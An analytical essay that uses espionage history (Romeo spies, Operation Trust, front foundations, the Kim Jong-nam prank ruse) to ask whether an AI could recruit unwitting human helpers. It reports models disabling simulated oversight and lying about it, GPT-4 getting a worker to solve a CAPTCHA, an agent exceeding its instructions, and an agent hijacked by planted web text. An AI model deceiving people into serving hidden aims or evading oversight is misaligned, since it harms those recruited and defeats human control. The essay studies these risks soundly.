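# Could an AI System Recruit People Who Do Not Know Whom They Serve? The Evidence from Espionage History

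## What is an unwitting intermediary, and why might an AI need one?

An unwitting intermediary is a person who carries out part of an operation without knowing who is behind it, what it is for, or both. Intelligence services have relied on such people for a century. A professor who introduces a younger colleague to a friendly foreign visitor may be helping that visitor find a spy to recruit, and may never learn of it. Criminals also use unwitting people, often to move money. Writers on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have suggested that an AI system might also use such people, because it can write, plan and pay but cannot pick up a parcel, sign a lease or walk through a locked door.

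How well that would work depends partly on AI systems and partly on people. The evidence about people is extensive. Court records, parliamentary inquiries and archives show how spies and fraudsters found helpers who did not know whom they served.

### The vocabulary, in one invented example

The Church Committee, the Senate select committee that investigated the CIA, the FBI and other American agencies, included a glossary in its 1976 final report. Several of the terms below appear there in much the same sense.

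Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to know which warships enter a certain harbour for repairs and how long they stay. Anyone on the quay can see them, yet many countries would treat reporting it to a foreign power as espionage. The service gives the job to Viktor, a case officer, meaning an intelligence officer who finds, recruits and directs sources. Viktor does not want to be seen in the harbour town, so he sets up Northquay Research, a consultancy with little more than a website and a telephone number. Northquay is a front organisation, meaning a real or invented company, foundation or charity that hides the true sponsor. It is also Viktor's cover, the general word for a guise that conceals whom somebody really works for. If someone calls the number and a receptionist answers, that is backstopping, which is support the service prepared in advance in case somebody checks.

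Northquay hires Marta, a retired harbour pilot who lives above the quay. Viktor's dealings with her follow the recruitment cycle, whose stages are spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and directing a source, then ending contact. He notices her name in a list of former pilots, learns about her circumstances, commissions a harmless piece of work, offers a regular arrangement, tells her what to look for, and one day stops writing. The middle of the cycle can take a long time. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), compiled for American counterintelligence staff, gives an FBI definition of cultivation as an "apparently casual but actually deliberate and calculated effort" to gain control of someone.

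Viktor and Marta never meet. Tomas, a local bookkeeper, forwards her reports and pays her invoices. This makes him a cutout, a go-between who keeps two parts of an operation from knowing each other. Tomas may be witting, the intelligence term for knowing that one works for a covert sponsor, or he may think he has an ordinary client. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* gives four definitions of a cutout. None requires the go-between to understand the operation, and two allow a device or mechanism in place of a person, so under those two a piece of software could also be a cutout.

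If Viktor had told Marta that Northquay was working for her own country's coastguard, that would have been a false-flag recruitment, which means recruiting someone by pretending to act for a different country, cause or employer. If he had instead paid a nineteen-year-old from a messaging app to photograph the yard one evening, the nineteen-year-old would have been a disposable agent, an untrained person recruited online for one or a few paid tasks, whom the sponsor expects to lose. The student who moves Northquay's money through his bank account, believing he has a job as a payments assistant, is a money mule if the money comes from crime. When he opened the account, the bank asked for his passport for identity verification, which means checking that a customer, employer or worker is who they claim to be.

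An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts. A programmatic posting is a job advertisement placed through a software interface by either an AI agent or a person's script. Because the Senate Select Committee used "agent" to mean a person who acts under an intelligence agency's direction, a recruited person is called a "source" or an "intermediary" below, except in the fixed phrase "disposable agent".

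### Four degrees of knowledge

"Unwitting" covers several states of mind, and they have different consequences. Marta could be in any of four.

Marta may be ignorant of any covert purpose and believe that Northquay sells figures on harbour congestion to shipping firms. She may be mistaken about the sponsor, understanding that the reports are secret and concern the navy but believing that the coastguard reads them. She may be suspicious but choose not to ask, having noticed that every question is about warships and that the pay is generous. Or she may be fully witting and know that she works for a foreign service.

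The definition of an unwitting intermediary covers the first two degrees and, in most cases, the third. The second is unusual because a person can be fully aware of spying and still be wrong about whom they are spying for. These differences also matter in court. Under the rule of innocent agency, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is treated as having committed it. But if the person being used deliberately avoided the truth, a court may treat that as knowledge.

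The sponsor's control also depends on how much the intermediary knows. The Senate Select Committee's glossary defines "control" as physical or psychological pressure that makes an agent respond to direction. If Marta doesn't know whom she is working for, Viktor has almost no control over her. He cannot threaten to expose her without revealing that there is something to expose. He has only his story and his money to keep her, and he loses her if she gets bored or finds a better client.

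An AI sponsor would make possible a mistake that the people who coined the older terms did not foresee. Marta could be right about the purpose of the work and which company's name is on the invoice, and still not know that no human had decided to hire her. On the scale above, this is a mistake about the sponsor.

### Why software might need a person

Much physical work is already for sale online. Laboratories, couriers, print shops and machine shops take orders through web forms, and their staff seldom know a customer's purpose. An AI agent with a working payment account can buy this work without recruiting anyone. It would need a recruit for jobs that no business sells, that a reputable business would refuse, or that require being in a particular place, such as reading a sign on a gate, plugging in a device, or carrying something past a guard. More capable robots would shrink this category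 over time, though a robot at a guarded entrance attracts more attention than a contractor.

Legal identity is a separate obstacle, because companies, leases, bank accounts and many cloud-computing accounts need a person who exists in law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. It also included 2025 results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing resources and unevenly on other parts of replication. These models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. But passing an identity check depends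 only partly on skill, because even a more capable model is not a legal person, though anybody who is one can hold the account for it.

Some barriers are smaller. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand platform TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

AI agents usually work for someone, which complicates the picture of a lone AI in search of helpers. Bengio and colleagues list permissions that a deployed system may hold, including starting financial transactions, opening accounts online and communicating with other systems. An agent inside a company may therefore be able to hire a contractor in the company's name and pay from the company's account. It would not need a front organisation because it could act through the company itself.

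### The idea in AI safety, 2008 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, gave an early version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He considered a mind that thinks like a human but a million times faster, so that it experiences a year in 31 seconds. A sceptic might say that such a mind poses no great threat because it can affect the world only as fast as it can order human hands to work. In reply, Yudkowsky asked the sceptic to picture human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside only through arms that move at microns per second. People in that position would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms.

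In his example of such a route, the AI would email designs to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order. One person on the internet, "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story", would receive the vials and mix them. The mixture would form a primitive molecular machine, which would build better ones. After about a week, the AI would no longer need people to do physical work for it.

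Yudkowsky called this strictly something he was thinking of, and he had warned earlier that adding details makes a story more convincing but less probable. The molecular machinery remains speculative. The human step involves nothing exotic, but he gives it a single line, which leaves open how the AI would find this person, which story would hold up, and how anyone would know that the vials had reached the right hands and been mixed properly. Blackmailing, paying and fooling someone also produce different kinds of recruits. A blackmailed person knows that somebody hidden is giving orders, a paid one may wonder, and only the fooled one is likely to be ignorant.

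*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, drops the assumption of superhuman speed. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assumed a great many copies of AI systems with roughly human abilities. He estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that these systems would coordinate against humanity, and put off explaining why they would.

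In Karnofsky's scenario, people lend the AIs their names, whereas Yudkowsky's recruit does an afternoon of physical work. Humans can switch off the AIs' servers, so the AIs need machines that appear to belong to someone else. Human allies would rent servers and buy property for them, and the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect because the premises would officially belong to people. The AIs would win these allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. An ally who accepts such a promise is fully witting. The Cold Takes essay mentions unwitting people only in passing, as possible helpers in manufacturing robots with hidden back doors.

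One reply, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that so many would be useful outside certain sectors. Its author, who admits to not being a specialist, still finds a takeover plausible without that many workers. The number hardly matters for recruitment, because a lease needs one signature whether one agent asks for it or a hundred million do.

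By 2026, researchers had broken the story down into abilities they could test. Bengio and colleagues name persuasion, deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), and the ability to carry out plans and delegate tasks among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. A good case officer needs all of these. They reported fairly simple examples of deception in laboratory settings, and judged in February 2026 that agents could not yet work alone for as long as a serious loss of control would require. But they also noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and their judgement about how long agents can work alone has quickly become dated.

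In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies on whether each measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the full range of that property, and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for persuasion and for strategic deception "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of the odds. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, which they put at one generation behind the frontier. No study scored high on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. This gap matters for recruitment because a model that persuades a test subject may not persuade a stranger who has a job and a family and whose bank may ask questions.

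### Who is behind the AI?

Discussions of AI and recruitment often run together three cases that differ in who wanted the thing done.

In one case, a person uses AI to recruit. Viktor has a language model write to Marta and two hundred other retired pilots, then keep corresponding with whoever answers. The intention is Viktor's throughout. Bengio and colleagues classify this as malicious use.

In another, an AI agent exceeds its instructions. A respectable shipping-data firm tells its agent to improve a forecast of harbour traffic. The agent lacks figures for the naval berths, so it advertises for a local observer, invents a client to make the job sound routine, and hires Marta. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knows about it. Under Bengio and colleagues' classification, this is a malfunction, specifically misalignment, which is a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers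 or users intended.

An outsider could also hijack the agent. Suppose someone plants instructions addressed to AI systems in a web page, and the same firm's agent reads them, mistakes them for part of its task, and places the advertisement. A human again intends the outcome, but that person is a stranger to the firm, which has itself become an unwitting intermediary.

Marta sees the same advertisement and the same fee in each case. A programmatic posting does not distinguish the cases either, since a script of Viktor's could have produced it. They differ in the firm's logs and in who gave which instruction. Those differences determine whether it would have helped to catch Viktor, to build and supervise agents better, or to secure them against planted text.

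The line between deliberate misuse and an AI exceeding its instructions is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models ordered to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A manager who gives an agent that kind of order leaves some room for deception without asking for it. Research on loss of control mostly concerns agents that exceed their instructions, and Uuk and colleagues consider only harm that no human intended, but they note that tests of persuasion are also relevant to deliberate misuse.

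### Six requirements

Any method of using unwitting people has to meet the same six requirements, whoever the sponsor is, so we can compare a Cold War foundation with a gig platform.

1. Reaching the person. The sponsor has to find someone with the right location, skill or access, and has to be able to contact them. Viktor needed a trained eye above one particular quay. For collecting a parcel, almost anyone in town would do.
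2. A believable cover. The story must survive the questions that the recruit will ask, and sometimes those of a spouse, a bank or a tax office. Backstopping takes money and preparation, and a cover for one afternoon needs less of it than a cover for five years.
3. Payment. The money has to arrive in a form that causes no alarm. It usually passes through an institution that must verify identities and keep records.
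4. A task that looks harmless. The person doing the work must be able to see it as innocent, which limits what the sponsor can ask for.
5. Confirmation that the person did it. Viktor can compare Marta's dates with other reports, or send a colleague to look. An AI agent may have only what people and cameras send it.
6. The person's silence afterwards. Neither the recruit's gossip nor a complaint to the police should lead anyone back to the sponsor.

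Ignorance makes some of these easier and others harder. It lets Marta regard the work as harmless, but it also keeps her from knowing which details matter. She may carefully record the arrival of every ferry and leave out the one frigate that came in after dark, and Viktor cannot correct her without giving something away. Silence is the most awkward. Marta has no reason to keep quiet, as a witting source who feared prison would, and she may describe the curious job to a neighbour who used to be in the navy. In the sponsor's favour, she has nothing to report as long as nothing seems wrong. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* quotes the intelligence scholar Angelo Codevilla to the effect that the hardest part of any counterintelligence case is realising that there is one.

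## How did intelligence services recruit people under a false flag?

Marta, the retired harbour pilot in the earlier example, would probably refuse to report on warships for a foreign navy, but she might gladly do it for her own country's coastguard. A service that recruits under a false flag picks a sponsor the target would accept and sends an officer who pretends to work for it.

A recruit under a false flag usually knows that the work is secret, so the task does not have to look innocent. It only has to be something the pretended sponsor would want. The deception can also shift blame, because a recruit who confesses will name the wrong country in good faith. Counterintelligence officers also use this method, posing as a foreign service to catch people willing to spy for it.

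### The recruitment cycle

Burkett's 2013 article *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes in more detail the stages that Viktor went through with Marta. Assessment covers a person's access to the information as well as their motives and weaknesses. Development includes a small first request, to see how the person responds. Training, regular meetings and debriefings follow recruitment, sometimes for decades. At the end, the case officer may hand the source to a colleague instead of breaking off contact.

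A false flag makes almost all of these steps harder. The officer must have his invented identity ready by the first meeting and keep it up at every later one. If he hands the source over, his successor must pass for the same nationality and know the same story.

Officers once learned most of this on the job. At the Advanced Training School of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, only two of the fifty blocks of instruction dealt with recruiting and handling sources. The school advised recruiters to study a person thoroughly before any approach and to give the impression of a powerful organisation, and its advice ended with an order, in capitals, not to try to buy people.

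### Why people agree: MICE and RASCLS

That last order stopped applying during the Cold War. According to Burkett, an average case officer would now say that people spy for "money, ideology, compromise, and ego", or MICE. Compromise means blackmail and other coercion. Burkett cites a Defense Department study by Katherine Herbig of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. In roughly the first three decades, 47% of the spies claimed to have done it for money, compared with 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. Spies who were never caught may have had other reasons.

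Burkett objects that MICE teaches officers to look for a flaw and exploit it. A committed source may lose interest if the officer treats him as hired help. Coerced sources do the minimum and may turn on the officer, which is why CIA training discourages coercion. Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and then argued that the KGB could protect him only if it knew who might betray him. Ames had come for money, but that motive does not explain very well why he then wrote down the names of almost every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

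Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, which stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. The psychologist Robert Cialdini identified these six influences in research on how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get people to comply. People tend to return favours, defer to those in authority, want what is running out, act in line with what they have already said, agree with people they like, and copy what others do. In one series of experiments, people accepted an option more often when Cialdini had first offered them a less attractive one than when he offered it alone. Burkett also cites research on American airmen captured in the Korean War. Their interrogators first got them to admit that life in the United States was imperfect, then had them write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually confessed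 on film to war crimes that had not happened.

The experiments are good evidence about everyday requests but weaker evidence about espionage, because no participant risked prison by saying yes and because Burkett connects the experiments to espionage with cases chosen after the fact. MICE lists reasons a person might spy, while RASCLS describes how an officer gets someone from a first conversation to a commitment.

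A false flag makes use of both the recruit's desire for consistency and her respect for authority. It appeals to an ideology she already holds, so she need not change sides or feel inconsistent. It also gives the officer the authority of the group he claims to represent. Burkett notes that most CIA cover stories are already designed to convey authority, through official status or the appearance of a successful business, and that officers dress to match.

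### A Danish officer in Paris

Markus Wolf spent three decades running the HVA, the foreign intelligence service of East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. He sent men to seduce West German women with access to secrets. According to *Romeo Spies*, a short history on the CIA's website, the HVA rejected 99% of candidates. Most of the chosen men were between 25 and 35, well educated and well mannered. The HVA trained them and gave them false identities, typically those of dead citizens or immigrants.

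In 1961 Wolf's service wanted to recruit an interpreter who worked at NATO's command centre in Paris. Three Romeo agents tried and failed. The fourth, a theatre director, told her that he was a Danish military intelligence officer. Denmark belonged to NATO, so she could tell herself that the papers stayed within the alliance. She fell in love with him and handed over NATO secrets when he visited.

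A devout Catholic, she became troubled by both the affair and the spying, and wanted to confess and to marry. The Romeo could not marry her because the West German authorities investigated anyone who wanted to marry a state employee with access to classified material, so he told her that his work prevented it. He arranged for her to confess to another East German officer posing as a Danish-speaking priest, who absolved her and encouraged her to continue.

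The operation therefore used at least five men, including the three who failed and the priest, as well as a Danish identity and repeated trips to Paris. The CIA's historians do not record how long it lasted or how it came to light. In the University of Nebraska Press's *Excerpt* (2019) from *Cold War Spy Stories from Eastern Europe*, scholars of Wolf's memoirs observe that he wrote only about sources whom the authorities had already exposed. If her story comes from him, the authorities had exposed her before he wrote about her.

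The details are less certain than the outline. The scholars cite a wedding from Wolf's memoir in which an HVA officer posed as a priest for a strict Catholic woman who felt guilty about living with her Romeo. In Persuasion's *Cold War Spies and Authoritarian Lies*, the ceremony takes place in a Copenhagen church, and a second Stasi officer plays the mother-in-law. These may be several operations or one story that changed as people retold it. Wolf also had reasons to polish the story, since he had to avoid further legal trouble and enjoyed comparisons with spy fiction. He left out how the service trained Romeos to exploit lonely women. A reviewer of the memoir in The New York Review of Books wondered whether anyone could still separate the man from the character.

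The archival evidence for the general method is stronger than the evidence for the priest. The NZ Herald reported that a researcher found a 1974 Stasi thesis, commissioned by Wolf, on getting spies into important West German offices. After checking it against other files for several years, the researcher identified the first Romeos Wolf sent to Bonn in the mid-1950s. But the HVA destroyed its records on its sources in early 1990, so much of the detail is lost.

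Other women were given a false employer instead of a false country. In July 1977 an interpreter at the American embassy met a man beside the Rhine who claimed to be a scientist at a research company devoted to world peace. In the CIA's version, they were engaged within three months and met monthly for twelve years, and she gave him thousands of documents without asking what he did with them. A Stasi defector betrayed them both in 1991. At her trial in 1996 she mainly wanted to know whether he had loved her, and the court gave her a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. Persuasion describes what is probably the same case, but says the relationship lasted seven years and she passed on hundreds of documents. In both versions she went years without knowing whom she served. Persuasion adds that, according to Stasi files, a scout had watched her for two years before the man approached her, which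 shows how much preparation a recruitment could involve.

The deception did not always last. The CIA's historians write that the women usually came to suspect that their Romeo worked for the other side, and that many broke off the affair when he asked them to spy. Some stayed despite their suspicions. A recruit who was mistaken about the sponsor at first could later learn the truth, or prefer not to know it.

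The woman recruited in Wolf's best-known Romeo case learned early who the sponsor was. *Lord of the Spies*, by the journalist Leslie Colitt (1996), describes how Gabriele Gast, a West German student, fell in love in 1968 with a man who said he was a technician. He and his superior soon told her that they were from the Stasi, accused her of being a Western agent, and made the affair depend on her help. She rose to deputy head of the Soviet section in West German intelligence. Because she knew whom she served, the HVA could give her a forged passport, a course in secret writing and coded radio messages. It also stationed an East German couple in West Germany solely to collect her films. When she tried to reduce her work in 1980, her lover's superior made clear that she would also see less of her lover. An officer pretending to be Danish could have used the affair in the same way, but could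 not have invited her to East Berlin for training or introduced her to Wolf.

The number of the women who served under a false flag is unknown. The CIA's historians count 40 women prosecuted for espionage in West Germany over four decades. A West German official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy* said about 30 secretaries and similar staff had been convicted since 1950. Neither count separates women who thought they were helping Denmark from those who knew they were working for East Germany.

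### The conspiracies that Moscow invented

A Romeo had to deceive one person, but in Operation Trust, which began in 1921, the Soviet secret police tried to deceive whole communities of exiles and the foreign services that supported them. The police built up a largely fictitious underground called the Monarchist Organisation of Central Russia, whose supposed leaders travelled abroad and told émigrés that a powerful opposition was waiting inside the country. Émigrés who would never have knowingly worked with the secret police were eager to work with people they believed were monarchists.

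The secret police made the story more convincing by helping exiles visit the Soviet Union. Vasily Shulgin, a monarchist politician in exile, crossed the border secretly in the winter of 1925, toured Kyiv, Moscow and Leningrad with the Trust's help, and returned safely. He published a book about the trip and so unknowingly vouched for the organisation. Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, had crossed a few months earlier to meet its leaders, and the secret police arrested and killed him. A sister operation, Syndicate-2, had already lured the anti-Bolshevik leader Boris Savinkov back to Russia, where the police imprisoned him.

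The Trust required officers who could pass as conspirators, safe passage over a guarded frontier, years of correspondence, and the patience to let some visitors go home. It lasted about six years, until Eduard Opperput, who had helped to run it, fled to Finland in 1927 and exposed it. The arrests and his disclosures firmly establish the outline of the operation. Historians depend heavily on the secret police's own files for its inner workings, and Soviet officials had reasons to make it look cleverer than it was.

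Maki Mirage, a Soviet operation against Japan in the Far East, is much harder to judge. In one account it worked like the Trust: the Soviet secret police ran "anti-Soviet" organisations and used them to give false information to Japanese intelligence, which believed that it sponsored and controlled them.

The historian Jon Chang uses the name for a broader operation in which Soviet services sent people of East Asian descent into China, Korea, Manchuria and Mongolia to gather intelligence, carry out assassinations and spread disinformation. He denies that it was mainly a false-flag operation. Officers who looked Russian were too conspicuous there, and their informants often betrayed them. Chang first put the number of East Asian agents at over 600, and later research raised it to more than 1,200. About a thousand came from three Soviet universities, including a school in Vladivostok that operated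 from 1924 to 1938.

These figures rest partly on biographies, family photographs and interviews, because Soviet officials closed or destroyed many of the files. Soviet authors also credited the operation with uncovering 200 Japanese agents in the Soviet Far East, but no Japanese record confirms that they existed. Maki Mirage shows that Moscow invested heavily in people who could pass as locals. It is poor evidence about false flags, because historians don't agree that it was a false-flag operation.

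### Mossad officers as Americans?

The most recent case is also the most disputed. Perry (2012), in *Foreign Policy*, reported that officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni militant group based in Pakistan that attacked officials and civilians in Iran. An American cover would presumably have helped, since a Sunni militant who would never help Israel might accept money from the United States.

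According to Perry, the Israelis carried American passports, paid in dollars and met Jundallah officials in London, among other places, in 2007 and 2008. American intelligence officers noticed, and their reports fed into internal memos. The news reached the White House, where President George W. Bush was furious. Perry does not say how many officers took part, how many meetings they held or how long the operation lasted, so it is impossible to estimate the resources it required beyond convincing papers, cash and people able to pass as Americans.

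Perry relied on six current or retired American intelligence officers, all anonymous. One had read the memos and another knew the case closely, but Perry did not publish the memos. The CIA and the White House did not comment in time, and the Mossad did not respond. An Israeli official then called the report "absolute nonsense". The Forward's *Israel Denies CIA Impersonation Report* attributes this unusually quick denial to fear of damaging relations with American intelligence, as the Pollard spy affair had in the 1980s. Israel would have had that motive whether the report was true or false. The official, quoted in emptywheel's *The False Flag Waves in the Fog*, also argued that Washington would have shut out Meir Dagan, then head of the Mossad, if the story were true. That proves little, because governments often hide their anger at an ally.

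Perry's sources also had motives. A sceptical commentary from MERIP (2012), a Middle East research organisation, pointed to antipathy in the Pentagon and the CIA towards their Israeli counterparts. A more serious problem is that Perry's officials had insisted that the United States barred even incidental contact with Jundallah, while Risen and Apuzzo (2014), in *Getting Close to Terror, but Not to Stop It*, found that there had been contact. Thomas McHale, a Port Authority detective from the New York area who served on an FBI task force, had informants inside the group's leadership. The FBI and CIA supervised them jointly until CIA lawyers objected, after which the FBI, and later the Pentagon, kept up the contact. Officials told Risen and Apuzzo that the United States never directed or approved Jundallah's attacks.

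So some Jundallah members who believed they were talking to Americans were right. This does not refute Perry, since both Americans and people posing as Americans could have approached the group. But Perry's sources were wrong or not fully candid about a central point, and no document or named witness has settled the matter. His report is best treated as a serious allegation.

### Where the effort went

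No service left a record of the hours it spent on each of the six requirements, so ranking them by effort is a matter of judgement. The believable cover appears to have taken the most work in every case where the details are known. The Trust's cover was almost the entire operation. The cover used on the interpreter in Paris required a second impostor when the first could not ease her conscience. Reino Häyhänen, a Soviet spy preparing for a foreign posting under a Finnish identity, travelled to the Arctic Circle and paid Sámi residents to say that he had lived and worked in Lapland from 1943 to 1949.

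Reaching the right person comes second in importance, and may come first for the Romeos. The HVA rejected nearly all its candidates, failed in three attempts on one interpreter, and may have watched another for two years. A man calling himself Peter Kraus was faster. He arrived in Bonn in 1965, claiming to be an engineer back from South Africa who wanted to resume his studies, and by June 1966 he was directing a senior secretary in the foreign ministry. Memoirs and magazine articles probably understate this work, because readers prefer stories about a false priest to accounts of a year of watching. Wolf wrote that much of the work was very boring.

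The remaining requirements were easier to meet. Gast refused all payment, and several other women spied for love. Stolen documents gave some confirmation that the source had done the job, and the service could compare them with papers from elsewhere. Recruits who knew they were breaking the law had reason to keep quiet. The exception was the interpreter, who wanted to confess, and the HVA needed a man posing as a priest to keep the confession contained.

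In each of these deceptions, the sponsor had to involve some people who knew about it. These included the false priest, the false monarchists and, if Perry is right, the false Americans. Some of those who knew, like Opperput, eventually talked.

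## How were people used through what looked like an ordinary job or grant?

A student with a travel grant, a woman acting in prank videos or a detective with a paying client may see nothing secret in the arrangement, unlike most recruits under a false flag. The sponsor therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone to take a risk, but can make only requests that an honest client might make.

### The student association that could afford to travel

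The United States National Student Association represented student governments at colleges across the country. From the early 1950s until 1967, the CIA secretly paid for most of its international work, hoping to weaken the Communist-dominated International Union of Students. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), an internal CIA history, describes the operation using the agency's files. The CIA released it in 2025 with long passages blacked out.

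The students were already looking for money. In May 1952 Helen Jean Rogers, one of the association's activists, complained that State Department officials called the students wonderful but had nothing to give them, and that the whole programme might fail for lack of a few thousand dollars. According to Warner, the CIA made sure that funds reached people who already wanted to fight Communism, so it had no need to coerce anyone.

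In the CIA's earliest subsidy programmes, a case officer sometimes handed over the money and said it came from an anonymous donor. The sums soon became too large to attribute to one donor, so the agency created dummy charitable foundations. It also passed money through real ones. Warner repeats the Church Committee's count for 1963 to 1966, which excludes the three biggest foundations, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. The other 164 foundations made 700 grants of more than $10,000, and at least 108 of those included CIA money. Nearly half of their grants for international activities did.

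Only some of the association's officers, and a circle of former officers, knew of the CIA's role. They faced up to 20 years in prison if they revealed it, according to The Daily Beast. Everybody else believed they belonged to an independent organisation, and in most respects they did. The CIA rarely interfered in political debates, and delegates passed resolutions against the Vietnam War while the agency was still funding the association. *Spying on Students* (Rohde, 2015), a review of a book on the affair, notes that the money went on salaries and travel. A delegate who flew to a conference abroad was doing ordinary student politics, and could not have learned from the task itself that the CIA also used the association as cover and as a recruiting ground.

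The association's finances looked stranger than its work. Its vice president for international affairs regularly had to explain how students could afford so much foreign travel, and why the foundations that paid for it would not fund anything at home. A writer for *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine, thought the association's overseas representatives behaved more like professional diplomats than students. Members of a rival group, Students for a Democratic Society, read its annual reports and publicly concluded that the government must be paying. Several people in New York's foundation world had guessed the same about the foundations, though nobody had officially told them.

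The secret came out through Michael Wood, the association's director of development, who could not understand why he had so little control over fundraising and threatened to resign. In March 1966 the president, Philip Sherburne, took him to lunch and told him that the reason was the association's ties to the CIA. Wood later lost his job and gave *Ramparts* a 50-page memo. The magazine presented this as an attempt to make the association cut those ties, while Warner thinks Wood was getting back at the people who had fired him.

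The reporters could check his story because foundations file tax returns. From 1957 the tax authorities required each foundation to list its donors on a confidential part of a form and its grants on a public part. Accountants often attached both lists to the public part, and clerks filed them that way. In 1964 Congressman Wright Patman had exposed several foundations that passed on CIA money, including the Price Fund. *Ramparts* found that a Boston family foundation had received $6,000 from the Price Fund that year and had given the student association $6,000. According to another release of the same CIA history, tax officials who knew about the funding had warned that computerised records would eventually expose it.

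Warner concludes that the agency needed funding sources that were both plausible and secret, but could not keep them that way for long. To look real, a foundation needs an address, an accountant and a file that strangers can read. Even so, the arrangement lasted about fifteen years. When it ended, members who had not known of the agency's role were furious with the officers who had. "The few who knew prostituted us all," said Robert Beyers, who had once handled the association's public relations.

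### Hired for a prank show

Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader, died on 13 February 2017 after an attacker smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Malaysian police arrested two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam. Both said they had been acting in a prank video.

After her release, Aisyah told the South China Morning Post how she was recruited. She was working as a masseuse in Kuala Lumpur when a taxi driver told her that a Japanese client wanted someone to appear in a reality show. The next day she met "James", whom the newspaper identifies as a North Korean agent. He said he made hidden-camera programmes for YouTube. He asked her to rub baby lotion on the hands of three strangers in a shopping mall and apologise, and he filmed her on his phone. She earned 400 ringgit (about $95) for fifteen minutes' work, compared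 with 20 ringgit from a massage customer.

More pranks followed at 500 ringgit each, now aimed at people's faces instead of their hands. James passed her on to a second man, "Chang", who spoke fluent Indonesian. The two men flew her to Cambodia for another shoot and talked about work in America. Two days before the killing, Chang gave her a $200 bonus.

On the day, Chang told her that the target was an arrogant boss at his company, so she should do the prank and get away quickly. He poured the liquid onto her hands, as he had before. She said that Huong reached Kim first, that he looked angry, and that she ran. She spent about three hours shopping and having lunch at the airport. When police came to her hotel two nights later, she assumed they were checking on foreign workers.

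Each earlier prank had been what the men said it was. Aisyah had touched several strangers, nobody had been hurt, and she had been paid, so by February her own experience supported the story better than any document could have. There were warning signs. The producer spoke neither English nor Indonesian and talked to her through a translation app, the fee was far above her usual earnings, and he had her passport. When she asked about the work, James told her that such shows were popular in Japan. She also told the newspaper that she never quite believed the promise of fame and thought only about the money. This account comes from someone who had faced a possible death sentence, and no court ever tested all of it.

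The deception required about six weeks of meetings, at least two handlers and several air fares, and one handler had to stand in the airport. Siti Aisyah's lawyer, Gooi Soon Seng, argued that the North Koreans had no reason to worry about the women afterwards, since neither knew anything that could expose the plot. He also said nobody had told the women to wear gloves or wash their hands.

### Private investigators and their clients

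Private investigators watch people for clients, who often prefer not to share their reasons. In July 2021, federal prosecutors in New York charged an Iranian intelligence officer and three others with plotting to kidnap a journalist in Brooklyn. Masih Alinejad soon identified herself as the target. According to the indictment, the plotters hired American investigators several times in 2020 and 2021, lied about who they were and why they wanted the surveillance, and moved money from Iran to pay for it. One investigator, Michael McKeever, later said his client had claimed to be looking for a debtor who had fled Dubai.

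The requests went beyond what a client chasing a debt would need, which is mostly an address. Prosecutors alleged that the network wanted large numbers of high-quality pictures, images of visitors and objects around the house, attention to the family's body language, and a live video feed of the home. But private investigators also meet obsessive clients whose money and motives are legal, and prosecutors charged none of those hired in this case. The accused organisers were in Iran, beyond the court's reach.

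Michael McMahon's case began much the same way and ended in a conviction. McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant, worked as a private investigator. In 2016 he took a job to find Xu Jin, a former official from the Chinese city of Wuhan who was living in New Jersey. McMahon said he believed he was helping a Chinese company recover stolen money. He searched records, watched a relative's house, and in 2017 helped find where Xu lived. The people behind the job were working for Fox Hunt, a Chinese government campaign to bring back people it accuses of corruption, and had flown Xu's elderly father over from China to press Xu to return.

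At the trial in 2023, prosecutors argued that McMahon had learned whom he was working for. They cited an article in his email about fugitives wanted by China, including Xu, and a message in which he suggested parking outside Xu's house to let Xu know somebody was there. The defence pointed out that McMahon had told local police about his surveillance and had brought in other former officers, which would be odd for a secret agent. The jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of China and of stalking, but acquitted him of conspiring to act as a Chinese agent.

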